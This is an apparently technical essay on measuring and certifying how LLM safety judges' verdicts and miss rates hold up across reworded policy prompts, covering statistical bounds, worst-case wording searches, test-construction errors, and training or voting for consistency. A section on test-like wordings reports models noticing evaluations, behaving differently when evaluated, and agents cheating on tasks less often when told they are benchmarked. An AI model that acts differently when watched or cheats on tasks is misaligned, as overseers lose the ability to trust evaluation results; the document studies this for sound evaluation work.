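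Testing a judge with a single prompt can't show how much its verdicts depend on that prompt, whatever statistic one computes. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists. A common reliability coefficient, which reflects how consistently the checklist items rank the answers, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts on 180 answers and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, so it mostly described the answers. Zhu concludes that a statement about the judge needs either correct labels or varied phrasings. Labels are enough to measure the accuracy of the model–prompt pair, but separating the model from the prompt takes more than one phrasing.

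### Equal treatment across wordings

A related idea from psychology is *measurement invariance*. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) defines it for groups of people who take the same test. If *x* is a score, *t* the true level of the trait and *g* the group, then the test is invariant when

$$F(x \mid t, g) = F(x \mid t),$$

where *F* is the distribution of scores. Two people with the same level of the trait then have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to.

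The definition carries over to judges if responses take the place of people and wordings take the place of groups. Equally harmful responses should then have the same chance of each verdict under every wording. According to *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), when invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the trait itself differs between the groups. For a judge, either it reacts to phrasing or the two instructions have it judge different things. The statistics can't distinguish these explanations, so someone still has to read the instructions.

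Measurement invariance is a weaker condition than stable verdicts because it only requires equally harmful responses to have the same distribution of verdicts under each wording. Individual verdicts can still flip when the wording changes, as long as the flips cancel out among equally harmful responses. A judge that gives every response the same verdict also meets the condition, even though its verdicts don't depend on harm.

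Agreement across wordings can also come from a shared bias. Philosophers of science call a result robust when several independent methods lead to it. The usual example is Jean Perrin's argument that atoms exist, in which very different experiments gave about the same value for Avogadro's number. An error in one experiment would be unlikely to appear in the others. Five paraphrases given to one model are much less independent, because the model's answers all depend on the same training.

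Kishore's simulation includes a bias of this kind. All three simulated models rated longer requests higher, by 0.23 points on a six-point scale for each standard deviation of length. Reliability and agreement with human raters were still high, and only a direct comparison of the errors with length revealed the bias. A safety judge biased towards polite language could likewise give stable verdicts under every wording of its policy and still miss polite requests for dangerous help.

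### What if the prompt never changes?

A developer who writes one instruction, freezes it, and certifies the model–prompt pair could object that she has no reason to care how the model would behave under wordings she will never use.

She is right for her own use of the judge. She needs only the single-wording claim, and she can establish it by testing that prompt on enough unsafe items. Generalizability theory also allows this. In Kishore's example, treating the three models as a fixed panel raises the reliability from 0.93 to 0.98, provided the researcher makes claims only about that panel.

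Her argument doesn't extend to content wording, because she can't control what users and agents write. It also fails once people outside her team use the figure. If she publishes "this model misses 1% of unsafe responses", another company may rely on it while running the model with its own policy, and the single-wording claim gives that company no bound on the miss rate.

Frozen prompts also change more than their owners might expect. The provider may update the model behind the same name, or the prompt may include a version number or retrieved documents that differ from day to day. Each of these changes the pair of model and prompt she tested. She could recertify after every change, which is a good policy if she notices the change and has fresh unsafe items to test on. Evidence that the judge is stable across wordings would make her less dependent on noticing every change.

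A certificate for a model–prompt pair should include the exact prompt and the model version. A certificate that names only the model should include evidence from other prompts.

### Imperfect synonyms and inconsistent people

A requirement to give the same verdict under synonymous instructions needs only instructions that have the same correct verdicts on the relevant items. This condition is much weaker than exact synonymy, so the requirement isn't empty even if philosophers and linguists are right to doubt, as they often do, that any two expressions mean exactly the same thing. For example, "accurate" and "factually correct" may differ in tone but not on any statement in the test set.

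Small differences in meaning can also go into the bound. Let *r* now be the overall error rate, and suppose that the correct verdict differs between the two wordings on a share *s* of all items. An error under the new wording then requires an error under the old one, a changed verdict, or a changed correct answer, so

$$r(w) \le r(w_0) + d(w_0, w) + s.$$

Suppose the certified error rate is 1%, 6% of verdicts differ between the two wordings, and careful readers find that the correct answer differs in 2% of cases (*s*). The error rate under the new wording is then at most 1% + 6% + 2% = 9%. The true rate may be much lower, because some of the changed verdicts may be correct responses to the changed meaning. The formula stops being useful when *s* is large, but then the wordings can't reasonably be called paraphrases.

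People aren't perfectly consistent under reworded guidelines either, although the annotators for Subasic and colleagues were much more consistent than the models. But a certified error rate has to be right whether people or models make the errors. If somebody certified a team of human reviewers at a 1% miss rate under one set of guidelines, we would also have to ask whether that rate still held after the guidelines were reworded.

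In practice, fifty reviewers will read an ambiguous clause in several ways, so their mistakes partly cancel out in an overall figure, whereas one model with one prompt may apply the same odd reading to a million records. Human variation is a good reason to accept small values of *d*, but it doesn't justify leaving *d* unmeasured.

### Is a guarantee for every prompt impossible?

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt. In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where Vassilev works, announced the result as a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts. If that were true, asking for a worst-case claim might seem pointless.

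The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unproved. It starts from the set of prompts that a policy forbids, which is infinite because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding a harmless opening about the weather. It then considers statements of the form "every program that prints this prompt is longer than *n*". Only finitely many programs are *n* or shorter, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

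Suppose a checker could verify the statement for some prompt. A short program could then search through all prompts and proofs until the checker verified the statement for one prompt, then print that prompt. For large *n*, this program would be shorter than *n*, which contradicts the verified statement. So there are truths about forbidden prompts that the checker can never verify.

But these truths concern the length of computer programs, and a guardrail only has to block harmful prompts, not verify such truths. Vassilev's conclusion that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy" doesn't follow, because a rule that blocks every prompt is finite and no attack gets past it. Such a rule is useless, so an interesting impossibility theorem would have to show that no guardrail can block all harmful prompts and still allow most harmless ones. The proof doesn't show this, because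 it puts no limit on how many harmless prompts the guardrail may block.

Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. This version has the same gap and another one. In one of its two cases, the statement that the checker fails to verify is false, so the failure is not a defect in the checker. A maximum length also makes the number of prompts finite, so a table listing the right decision for each would be a perfect guardrail. Vassilev is right that there are far too many prompts to test, and nobody could build that table, but this practical limit doesn't make a perfect guardrail logically impossible.

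The conclusion may still be true in practice, since attackers keep finding new ways past guardrails and can phrase a request in endless ways. But it would only rule out guarantees that cover every possible prompt. A worst-case claim covers a declared set, such as 50 wordings of a policy or all the ways of adding up to 20 tokens to a request, and a judge could still be right on everything in that set.

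NIST's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem either. Vassilev recommends searching constantly for prompts that get through, updating the guardrails against them, and limiting the damage when one succeeds. A certificate that states which wordings it covers fits this routine well, because anyone who finds a wording that gets through can check whether it was covered. If it was, the certificate was wrong; otherwise, the developer can add the wording and test again.

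## How can invariance to wording be tested?

To test whether a judge's failure rate holds across wordings, a developer has to run the judge with many wordings, because nobody can reliably tell from the text which ones will cause errors. In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) took 11,469 quiz questions, had open models write nine variations of each, and tried to predict which versions a model would answer correctly. On one set of questions, the best method was right about 66% of the time, compared with a little over half for always predicting that the model would answer incorrectly. Some of that gain probably came from identifying hard questions rather than bad wordings. When asked whether it could answer, Llama 3.1 answered yes nearly every time and was wrong more often than right.

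### A procedure

1. State the claim and the set of wordings before running anything. The claim may concern the average wording, a share of wordings or the worst one.
2. Collect wordings from several sources, such as people who write policies, prompts already in use, and models from different developers.
3. Have people who did not write the wordings, and have not seen the verdicts, check that the meaning is the same.
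4. Run some prompts twice without changes to measure repeat noise, using the software that will run the judge in practice.
5. Run every item under every wording, or a balanced sample of the combinations, and save each verdict.
6. Add edits that do change the correct verdict.
7. Hold back some wordings until the judge, its threshold and the scoring program are final.
8. Report refusals and unreadable replies separately for each wording.

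Running every item under every wording (step 5) lets the developer compare wordings fairly. In JudgeSense, Bellibatlu and colleagues paired different instructions with different items, so they can measure how often a judge flips but not which instruction is the most stable. Saving each verdict matters because totals hide flips. Tran (2026) describes an edit in *perturber*, a tool for rewording prompts, that swaps easily confused words. The edit left the accuracy of every model tested nearly unchanged but changed about fifty of each model's answers.

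Held-back wordings (step 7) can be used as a test only once. If the judge fails on them and the developer fixes the judge, the same wordings can't show that the fix works on new ones.

A test should report refusals separately because they don't occur at random. One judge in JudgeSense, Claude Sonnet 4.5, declined about a quarter of its calls on a task built from medical papers about COVID, while most other judges declined none. Dropping those items would leave a result that looks clean but covers only the less sensitive part of the test. A rewording can also cause a refusal, so the remaining items may differ between wordings. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore report how often a judge refused under exactly one of two wordings, and recompute their results with every refusal counted as a disagreement. For a miss rate, how to count refusals depends on the system around the judge. If a response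 goes through whenever the judge returns no verdict, a refusal on an unsafe response is a miss.

### Finding wordings and checking their meaning

A language model can write thousands of paraphrases quickly, but they tend to resemble each other. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write 10,000 variations of a judge's prompt, then deleted those that were too similar until 100 remained. A more varied pool is useful for finding problems, but it no longer reflects how often each kind of phrasing occurs. A result such as "95% of wordings pass" would therefore describe the pool, not what people write.

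Tran's tool makes one small change at a time from a catalogue of 68, such as adding spaces or changing the style of quotation marks. Most of the changes are exactly reproducible, so two laboratories can apply the same ones. The paraphrases are not, because a language model writes new ones each time, so a developer who uses them should publish them.

It is hard to check whether a reworded prompt keeps its meaning. Tran had Llama 3.3 70B compare 313 pairs of original and altered texts, and measured how much of the text had changed to make sure the model wasn't just approving near-copies. On average, the model rated the meaning as unchanged for 67% of the changes meant to preserve it and 15% of those meant to alter it. The second figure is a useful control because it would be 100% if the model approved everything. But the model also approved a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that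 begins "Why did the capital of France", which could hardly be the start of a request for the city's name.

Razavi and colleagues give an example that is easier to overlook. "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" became "At which geographical location do the Blue and White Niles meet". The model answered "Sudan's confluence", which they mark wrong because the answer key has "Khartoum". The answer is unhelpful, but the reworded question no longer specified a city.

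Unanimous approval also doesn't mean much if the checkers aren't independent. Bellibatlu and colleagues used models to check whether their paired instructions were equivalent, and every validator agreed that they were. But the validators turned out to have consulted the program that generated the pairs, and its built-in equivalence tests, instead of judging the text, so Bellibatlu and colleagues discarded the result. No independent judge, human or model, has scored their forty pairs.

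### How many wordings are enough?

Suppose a developer draws *n* wordings independently from a declared distribution and the judge passes under all of them. If only a share *s* of the distribution would pass, the chance of *n* passes in a row is *sⁿ*. That chance is below 5% whenever *s* is smaller than

$$0.05^{1/n},$$

so the developer can say with 95% confidence that at least this share of the distribution passes. This is the calculation that gave a bound from 300 responses without a miss, with wordings in place of responses.

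JudgeSense and the experiment by Subasic and colleagues each used five wordings. Even if five wordings were drawn at random and all passed, a developer could claim with 95% confidence only that at least 55% of the distribution of wordings would pass. With ten wordings, all passing, the figure rises to 74%, and it takes 59 to reach 95%. If one wording fails, she needs 93 in total to reach 95%. She has to fix the number in advance, because someone who keeps adding wordings until the result looks good will eventually succeed by chance.

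So far this treats each pass as a fact, but a pass is itself an estimate from a limited number of items. Say that a wording passes if the judge catches all of 299 unsafe responses. A wording with a true miss rate above 1% will then still pass up to 5% of the time. A randomly drawn wording passes with a probability of at most *s* + 0.05(1 − *s*), where *s* is now the share of wordings with a miss rate of at most 1%. Solving for *s* gives a slightly lower guarantee:

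$$\frac{0.05^{1/n}-0.05}{0.95}.$$

| Wordings, all passing | Guaranteed share if passes are certain | Guaranteed share if bad wordings pass 5% of the time | Runs of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54.9% | 52.6% | 1,495 |
| 10 | 74.1% | 72.8% | 2,990 |
| 29 | 90.2% | 89.7% | 8,671 |
| 59 | 95.0% | 94.8% | 17,641 |
| 299 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 89,401 |

The correction is small, but it requires a fresh set of unsafe responses for each wording, or 17,641 labelled responses for 59 wordings. Using the same 299 responses for every wording takes far less labelling, but the passes are then no longer independent, because an unusually easy set could let every bad wording pass. In the worst case, confidence drops from 95% to about 90%. Testing 72 wordings on 368 shared responses restores it to 95% and takes about 26,500 runs.

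A bigger practical problem is that good judges fail this test. A judge that misses 0.2% of unsafe responses under every wording has only a 55% chance of catching all 299 under one wording, and practically no chance of doing so under 59 wordings with fresh responses each time. The developer can fix this by using more responses and allowing some misses. With 3,000 unsafe responses per wording, the developer can accept up to 20 misses. A wording with a true miss rate of 1% would average 30 misses and pass less than 5% of the time, while one with a rate of 0.2% would average 6 and almost always pass. Testing 59 wordings this way takes 177,000 runs.

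### Random draws or a search for the worst wording?

A random sample can easily leave out a rare bad wording. If one wording in a hundred makes the judge miss half of all unsafe responses, 59 random draws have only a 45% chance of including such a wording. A developer who wants to find it should search for it deliberately rather than rely on random sampling.

A developer can search for the worst wording by running many wordings on a few items each, dropping those with the fewest errors, and spending the remaining runs on the rest. Maia Polo and colleagues use elimination in rounds to find the best prompt for a task, and the same method would find the worst if it kept the wordings with the most errors instead. If a developer runs 100 wordings on 100 unsafe responses each, the worst ten on 1,000 more each, and the single worst of those on 3,000 new responses, the total is 23,000 runs. Testing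 every wording on 3,000 responses would take 300,000.

The search takes little compute because it is crude. If most wordings have a 1% miss rate, each will have about one miss in the first round. A wording with a 5% miss rate would have about five and probably be kept, but one with a 2% miss rate would probably be eliminated.

A final test on fresh responses is essential because the worst result out of many is partly bad luck. If 100 wordings each had a true miss rate of 1% and their errors were independent, the worst would usually show at least 7 misses in 300 responses, or 2.3%.

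One confirmed bad wording disproves a worst-case claim about any set that contains it. Finding none proves the claim only if the set is finite and the developer has tested all of it. A search for bad wordings also can't show how common they are, because it selects for them. Developers who both search and sample at random should keep the results separate. Adding wordings from the search to the random sample would make the judge look worse than it is in ordinary use, and substituting them for awkward random draws would be a less obvious form of cheating.

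### Estimating a hundred wordings from a few runs

Maia Polo and colleagues offer a way to reduce the cost, called PromptEval. It borrows a formula from educational testing, where some students are stronger and some questions harder. Here wording *i* has a quality $\theta_i$, item *j* has a difficulty $\beta_j$, and the chance of a correct answer is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

A wording with a quality of 2 has a 73% chance on an item with a difficulty of 1, and a 50% chance on one with a difficulty of 2. The method runs a small sample of the combinations of wordings and items, estimates all the qualities and difficulties from the results, and uses the formula to fill in the rest. Each wording's estimated score is its average over the items. To keep the sample balanced, the method repeatedly picks a wording with the fewest runs so far and pairs it with an item that also has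 few.

The method works well for typical wordings. On benchmarks with 100 or more prompts, 200 runs, or about 1% of all combinations, were usually enough to estimate the median score accurately. Estimating scores for the best and worst wordings took more runs. Maia Polo and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-4o-mini as a judge, using their 100 prompts. Some prompts led it to give all four models higher scores. These increases didn't fully cancel out when the models were compared, and the ranking changed in 36% of the prompts. The models had similar abilities, though, so two of them could easily swap places.

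PromptEval is much less suitable for bounding the rate of a rare failure. With a miss rate of 1%, 1,600 runs on unsafe responses would contain about 16 misses spread over 100 wordings. Most wordings would have none, so the data could hardly distinguish a wording with a miss rate of 0.5% from one with a rate of 2%. The formula also assumes that a wording affects all items alike. If one wording made the judge overlook only requests about poisons, its estimated accuracy would be slightly lower overall, but the results would not show the pattern.

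The proof behind PromptEval's estimates shows only that they approach the true values as the numbers of wordings and items grow without limit, if the formula is correct. It gives no margin of error for a real test. A developer could sensibly use PromptEval to choose which wordings to run in full, then base the certificate on the full runs.

### Has the rewording changed the answers?

A smaller question is whether rewording changes a judge's answers on one particular item at all. If the judge samples its answers, comparing one run under each wording can't settle this. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare groups of answers instead:

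1. Collect *k* answers to the original prompt and *k* to the reworded one.
2. Measure how similar the answers to the original are to each other, and how similar they are to the answers in the other group.
3. Compute a single number for how much these two sets of similarities differ.
4. Pool the 2*k* answers, split them at random into two new groups of *k*, and compute the number again. Repeat this *B* times.

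If *c* of the *B* random splits give a difference at least as large as the real one, the *p*-value is (1 + *c*)/(1 + *B*). If rewording has no effect, all the answers come from the same distribution, so they are exchangeable and the real split should look like a random one.

Rauba and colleagues designed this method for free text and measure similarity with an embedding model. For a judge, comparing the verdicts directly is better, because an embedding model could rate "the response is safe" and "the response is unsafe" as nearly the same. Suppose a judge says "unsafe" in 15 of 20 runs under one wording and 6 of 20 under another. Randomly splitting those 40 verdicts into two groups of 20 produces a gap at least that large only about 1% of the time, so the rewording almost certainly had an effect.

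Failing to find a difference shows much less than finding one. With five runs under each wording, even 4 verdicts of "unsafe" against 1 would not be clear evidence of a difference, because splitting the ten verdicts at random produces a gap at least that large about a fifth of the time. A developer who tests many items has the opposite problem. With 1,000 items and a cutoff of 5%, up to about 50 will look affected by chance alone, so the cutoff has to be stricter.

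A significant result also doesn't show whether the judge got worse, so this kind of test can't replace counting misses. It is better suited to diagnosis. For example, a developer can use the same procedure to compare a model's answers before and after some date under one unchanged prompt, which would help them notice that the provider had updated the model.

### Errors in the test itself

A faulty test of invariance to wording can produce convincing numbers. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of JudgeSense after reviewers found serious errors, and they describe the errors in detail.

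In one template, the question was whether a response contained factual errors, so the right answer for an accurate response was NO. In other templates, the question was whether the response was correct, so the right answer was YES. When a judge answered both correctly, the scoring program counted the different answers as a flip. The apparent flip rate was nearly the same for every judge, which pointed to a fault in the template, because real sensitivity varies between models.

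The items that asked for a choice between two candidates had the opposite problem. The correct candidate always came first, so a judge that always answered A would have looked perfectly accurate and consistent. Most judges did get a perfect consistency score on those tasks. The new version shows each pair in both orders, so always answering A is right exactly half the time.

The paper also described its 75 items as coming from published benchmarks, but they were written directly into the program's code. No statistic computed from the verdicts could have revealed this. The new version records which dataset and entry each item came from, and the program stops if it can't load the source.

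The rebuild had new errors. The program rotated through templates while alternating between correct and incorrect statements, and the two cycles ran in step, so the template revealed the answer. Some responses also appeared in several pairs with contradictory labels, so a judge that reasoned consistently would be marked wrong on nearly half the preference items. The third error came from correcting for people's tendency to prefer longer responses. Bellibatlu and colleagues removed items until the longer response won exactly half the time, but the way they chose those items left one group with far more unanimous human votes than the other (54% against 16%), so a judge that was good at close calls would have looked biased about length.

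All of these passed the checks that existed at the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues found the errors in the rebuild by checking how well a rule that ignores meaning would do, such as always picking the longer response, and by looking for patterns that predicted the answer. Any developer can do the same before running the judge.

The withdrawn version also relied on judges from a single developer. In the new version, grouping the judges by developer makes the margins of error about 1.4 to 1.6 times wider. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an estimate that nine frontier judges from seven model families provide only about two votes' worth of independent information, because they make many of the same mistakes. The check on meaning can have the same problem if the model that checks the paraphrases comes from the judge's developer, since it may misread a clause as the judge does and approve a wording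 that people would reject.

### Wordings that sound like a test

Testing a sample of wordings supports claims only about wordings of the same kind. This is a problem if every wording in the sample sounds like a test, because recent models often notice when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which, in 96% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

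Noticing a test would be harmless if it didn't change what a model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this lack of change *evaluation invariance*. Anthropic's figures, which cheema quotes, suggest that Mythos 5.2 often lacks it. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a review of the model's internal states linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The figure doesn't show whether that awareness made the choices better or worse.

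Experiments that change the prompt have had mixed results. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models as agents at OpenAI. All six did worse on safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective of the evaluation or an incorrect one moved the success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

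peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task on which models tend to cheat, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the earlier Fable 5.1 barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative. It is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the added line doesn't just announce a test. It also hints at what the test measures.

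These experiments tested agents, so they don't show that a judge changes its verdicts when it recognises a test. But judges are often the same models, so a developer has reason to check. Suppose all 59 wordings ask the judge to "evaluate the following response" and list the permitted labels. The judge could return the same verdicts under all of them, but be stricter or more lenient when the same policy appears inside a long prompt from a customer's support system. The flip rate across the 59 wordings would be low, but it wouldn't measure that difference.

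The best protection is to take wordings and items from real use. OpenAI did this for the content that a monitor reads by rerunning past Codex tasks. For instructions, a developer can collect the prompts that customers already use. She can also run the judge on the same items with and without a line that identifies the task as a benchmark of judges, and compare the miss rates. If the rates differ, the results from test-like wordings don't carry over to real use.

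### A worked report

For example, a company might sell a judge that checks chatbot responses against a shared content policy, which each customer writes in its own words. The company might want to claim that the judge misses at most 3% of unsafe responses under most of those wordings.

The company picks 46 customers at random and takes one wording from each. Three reviewers who haven't seen any verdicts reject six wordings that change the rule. The company then runs the finished judge under the other 40 wordings, and under its own, on 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe responses from real traffic. A wording passes if the judge misses at most 19 of the unsafe responses, because a wording with a true miss rate of 3% or more would produce so few misses less than 2.5% of the time.

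| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Raw flip rate between the company's wording and a customer's, on average | 5.0% |
| Repeat noise | 1.6% |
| Excess flip rate | 3.4 points |
| Raw flip rate on unsafe responses | 1.5% |
| Raw flip rate on safe responses | 8.5% |
| Misses under the company's wording | 8 of 1,000 |
| Misses under the customers' wordings | 4 to 17 for 39 wordings, 26 for the other |
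| False alarm rate | 3.0% under the company's wording, 6.5% on average under the customers' |
| Correct changes of verdict after an edit that changes the rule | 94 of 100 |
| Refusals and unreadable replies | 0.3% of runs, included in the misses and false alarms |

The 5% flip rate would be misleading on its own. Most of the flips are on safe responses, where rewording more than doubles the false alarms. On unsafe responses, a rewording flips 15 verdicts on average. Nine are new misses and six are old misses that the judge now catches, so average misses rise only from 8 to 11. The company doesn't subtract repeat noise from the misses, because a customer's system will let a missed unsafe response through whatever caused the error. The edited rules show that the judge's stability doesn't come merely from ignoring the policy.

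One wording fails, with 26 misses. Its observed miss rate of 2.6% is below the 3% limit, but a wording with a true rate of 3% would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. The company can't drop this wording after seeing the result. With one failure among 40 wordings, the company can be 97.5% confident that at least 86% of wordings would pass. Another 2.5% allows for the chance that the shared set of 1,000 unsafe responses was unusually easy, which brings the overall confidence down to 95%.

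The company can therefore claim, "With 95% confidence, this judge misses at most 3% of unsafe responses under at least 86% of the wordings that our customers write and our reviewers accept, for responses from the same source as our test set." It should publish the false alarm rates, the model version and the wordings with this claim.

A customer can't tell from the claim whether its own wording is among the 86%. It can find out by running the judge with its own prompt on the same 1,000 unsafe responses, for one fortieth of what the company spent on them.

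## Can insensitivity to wording be built in?

A developer whose judge fails under some wordings can try to fix the judge instead of publishing a weaker claim. She can train the model to react less to phrasing, which may lower the flip rate but doesn't give a bound on it. Or she can keep the wording from varying by building a system around the model that votes over a fixed set of wordings, rewrites inputs into a standard form, or locks the rubric. This can rule out some flips completely, but any guarantee then applies to the whole system, not to the model alone.

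### Training a model to score paraphrases alike

Pinneri and Louizos measured flips in six guard models because they wanted to train them away. Their method needs no human labels. The guard scores a response and its paraphrases, a rule combines the scores into one target for the whole set, and training pulls each score towards that target. If the *n* paraphrases score $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ and the target is $\hat{p}$, training minimises

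$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |p_i - \hat{p}|.$$

Training a guard to give every phrasing of a text the mean of their scores can teach it the wrong verdict. Suppose a guard gives five phrasings of a hateful remark safety scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.98, and flags the three that fall below its threshold of 0.5. The mean is 0.51, so a guard that learned to give all five that score would pass them all.

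Training towards the mean gave very low flip rates, apparently by pushing scores towards "safe". In some guards, nothing scored below 0.25 any more, and accuracy fell on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human safety labels. One likely reason is that the guards already rated most of the text safe. The loss includes no correct labels, so a guard can easily become consistent by rating everything safe.

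Pinneri and Louizos therefore choose the target based on how the scores are distributed. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, which is 0.20 in the example, and the guard learns to flag all five. If a few score much lower, the target is the 75th percentile, and if the scores are balanced, it is the 40th. The target is usually close to the scores of the larger group, so a guard that is wrong about most paraphrases of a text learns to be wrong about all of them.

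With this target, flip rates fell by an average of 58% across the six guards. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose for five of the six, and the average change was 1.6 percentage points.

The 58% figure is hard to interpret because the flip rates behind it weight the three score bands equally, regardless of how many responses each band holds. Responses can also move between bands. For example, temperature scaling, which stretches or shrinks a guard's scores around 0.5, can't change any label, yet it cut ShieldGemma's flip rate in the middle band from 50% to 3%, presumably because many stable responses moved into that band. The safe band is better evidence because it holds most of the responses. The average flip rate of the three larger guards in that band fell from 0.30% to 0.08%.

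The improvement only partly carried over to new styles. Pinneri and Louizos rewrote responses as Shakespeare, legalese, melodrama and pirate talk, none of which the guards had seen in training. Flips in the unsafe band fell for all six guards. But flips in the safe band rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for Llama Guard 3 8B, from 13.3% to 17.0% for Llama Guard 3 1B, and from 18.9% to 26.9% for Granite Guardian 8B. These three guards probably flipped more verdicts overall after training, and the extra flips would mostly be false alarms.

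Individual scores show other side effects. Llama Guard's score for "Prevent any unauthorized access." fell from 0.90 to 0.44, so the guard now flags this ordinary security advice. The gap between the scores for a sentence about the Mexican flag and a pirate-style rewording of that sentence narrowed from 0.64 to 0.12, but the two still get different labels because their new scores are 0.56 and 0.44.

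Keeping correct labels in the loss doesn't remove the trade-off. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, trained a reward model, which scores responses so that developers can train other models on the scores. If *R* is the model's score, *s* the human score, *y* a response and *ỹ* its paraphrase, they minimised

$$(R(y)-s)^2 + \alpha\,(R(y)-R(\tilde{y}))^2,$$

with *α* set to 10. They then tested how often the model preferred the better of two responses, before and after changes such as typos, added quotation marks and paraphrase. Training on paraphrases also helped with the other kinds of change. On safety questions, the loss of accuracy under these changes shrank from 9.2 points to 5.8. But accuracy on the original texts fell from 84.6% to 78.9%, and accuracy on the altered texts fell from 75.3% to 73.1%. The steadier model was worse at both. Wu and colleagues suggest that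 this happened because their training data contained no explicit safety examples.

These two experiments varied the content. Lim and colleagues vary the instruction wording instead, training safety judges on increasingly varied phrasings of a rubric, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses "consistency" training for a different purpose, to make a guard's verdict follow from the policy and the guard's own written reasoning. That needn't make the guard insensitive to phrasing.

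Training produces a new model, so any bound on the old one no longer applies. The new model may have a smaller *d*, the share of unsafe items whose verdict changes with the wording, but the developer has to measure *d* again with paraphrases she didn't use in training.

### Voting over several wordings

Subasic and colleagues gave a judge the same instruction in five wordings and combined its verdicts. When they kept only verdicts that more than half of the wordings produced, the correlation with human ratings was 0.55 to 0.63 on three datasets, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for the best single wording. Much of this gain may come from leaving out hard items, since 41% of items on rating tasks had no majority verdict. Plain averaging keeps every item and still gave a higher correlation than the best single wording, at 0.54 to 0.55.

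Subasic and colleagues also tried *selective aggregation*, because running five prompts takes five times as much compute as running one. A small classifier reads the prompt and the item and predicts whether the first verdict will match the vote. If so, the system skips the remaining prompts. This reproduced 86% of the full vote's decisions, compared with 44% for a single prompt. They calculate that it uses about twice as much compute as a single prompt.

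Rating tasks probably need more calls per item than Subasic and colleagues estimate. Their calculation assumes that 69% of all items stop after one call, but 69% is the classifier's success rate on items whose first verdict matches the vote. On rating tasks, the first verdict matches the vote for only 44% of items. If the classifier's error rates are the same there, about 39% of items stop early and the average is about three calls. They also note that they didn't compare their vote with repeated runs of one prompt, so some of the benefit may come from repetition and not from varied wording.

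How much a vote helps depends on whether the wordings fail on the same items. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 unsafe responses under five wordings and misses 100 under each. If the misses are independent, a majority misses a response with probability

$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086.$$

Suppose instead that the model misses the harm in the same 80 responses under every wording, and that each wording's other 20 misses fall at random among the rest.

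| Errors | Missed under one wording | Two wordings disagree on | Missed by the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 180 | about 9 |
| Mostly shared | 100 | about 39 | about 80 |

For a judge with this miss rate, the flip rates of a few percent that researchers have measured fit the second row much better. In general, if each wording has a miss rate of *m* and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, two wordings disagree on a share

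$$2m(1-m)(1-\rho)$$

of unsafe items. Here *ρ* is about 0.78. A low flip rate is good news, but it also leaves a vote very little to correct.

Adding other models helps less than one might expect. A standard formula converts *n* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

The five wordings above are equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) built ten judges from five open models with two prompt styles each in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. Judges with different prompt styles shared their errors just as much as judges with the same style. Three frontier models from different companies were more accurate but had a correlation of 0.56. On a set of safety comparisons, those three were right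 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates that nine judges provide about as much information as two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Better voting rules closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried giving one model different strategies on competition mathematics and found that this didn't solve the problem either.

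### What a certificate for a vote covers

A vote can still be useful for certification. The developer fixes five wordings, the model version and the voting rule, and treats them as one judge. The model never receives any other instruction, so rewording the instruction can't change the verdict. If the vote catches all of 300 randomly drawn unsafe responses, the earlier bound of about 1% applies to it. She can't claim 0.2% by counting all 1,500 verdicts, because only 300 responses were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that counting every vote as separate evidence created a spurious significant difference in up to 28% of their comparisons.

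The bound doesn't apply to the individual wordings. If exactly two of five wordings missed each response, the majority vote would still catch everything, but the average wording would miss 40%. The vote can also miss more than the individual wordings do. It misses a response only when at least three wordings miss it, so if each of the five misses 1% of responses, the vote can miss up to 5/3 of 1%, or about 1.7%.

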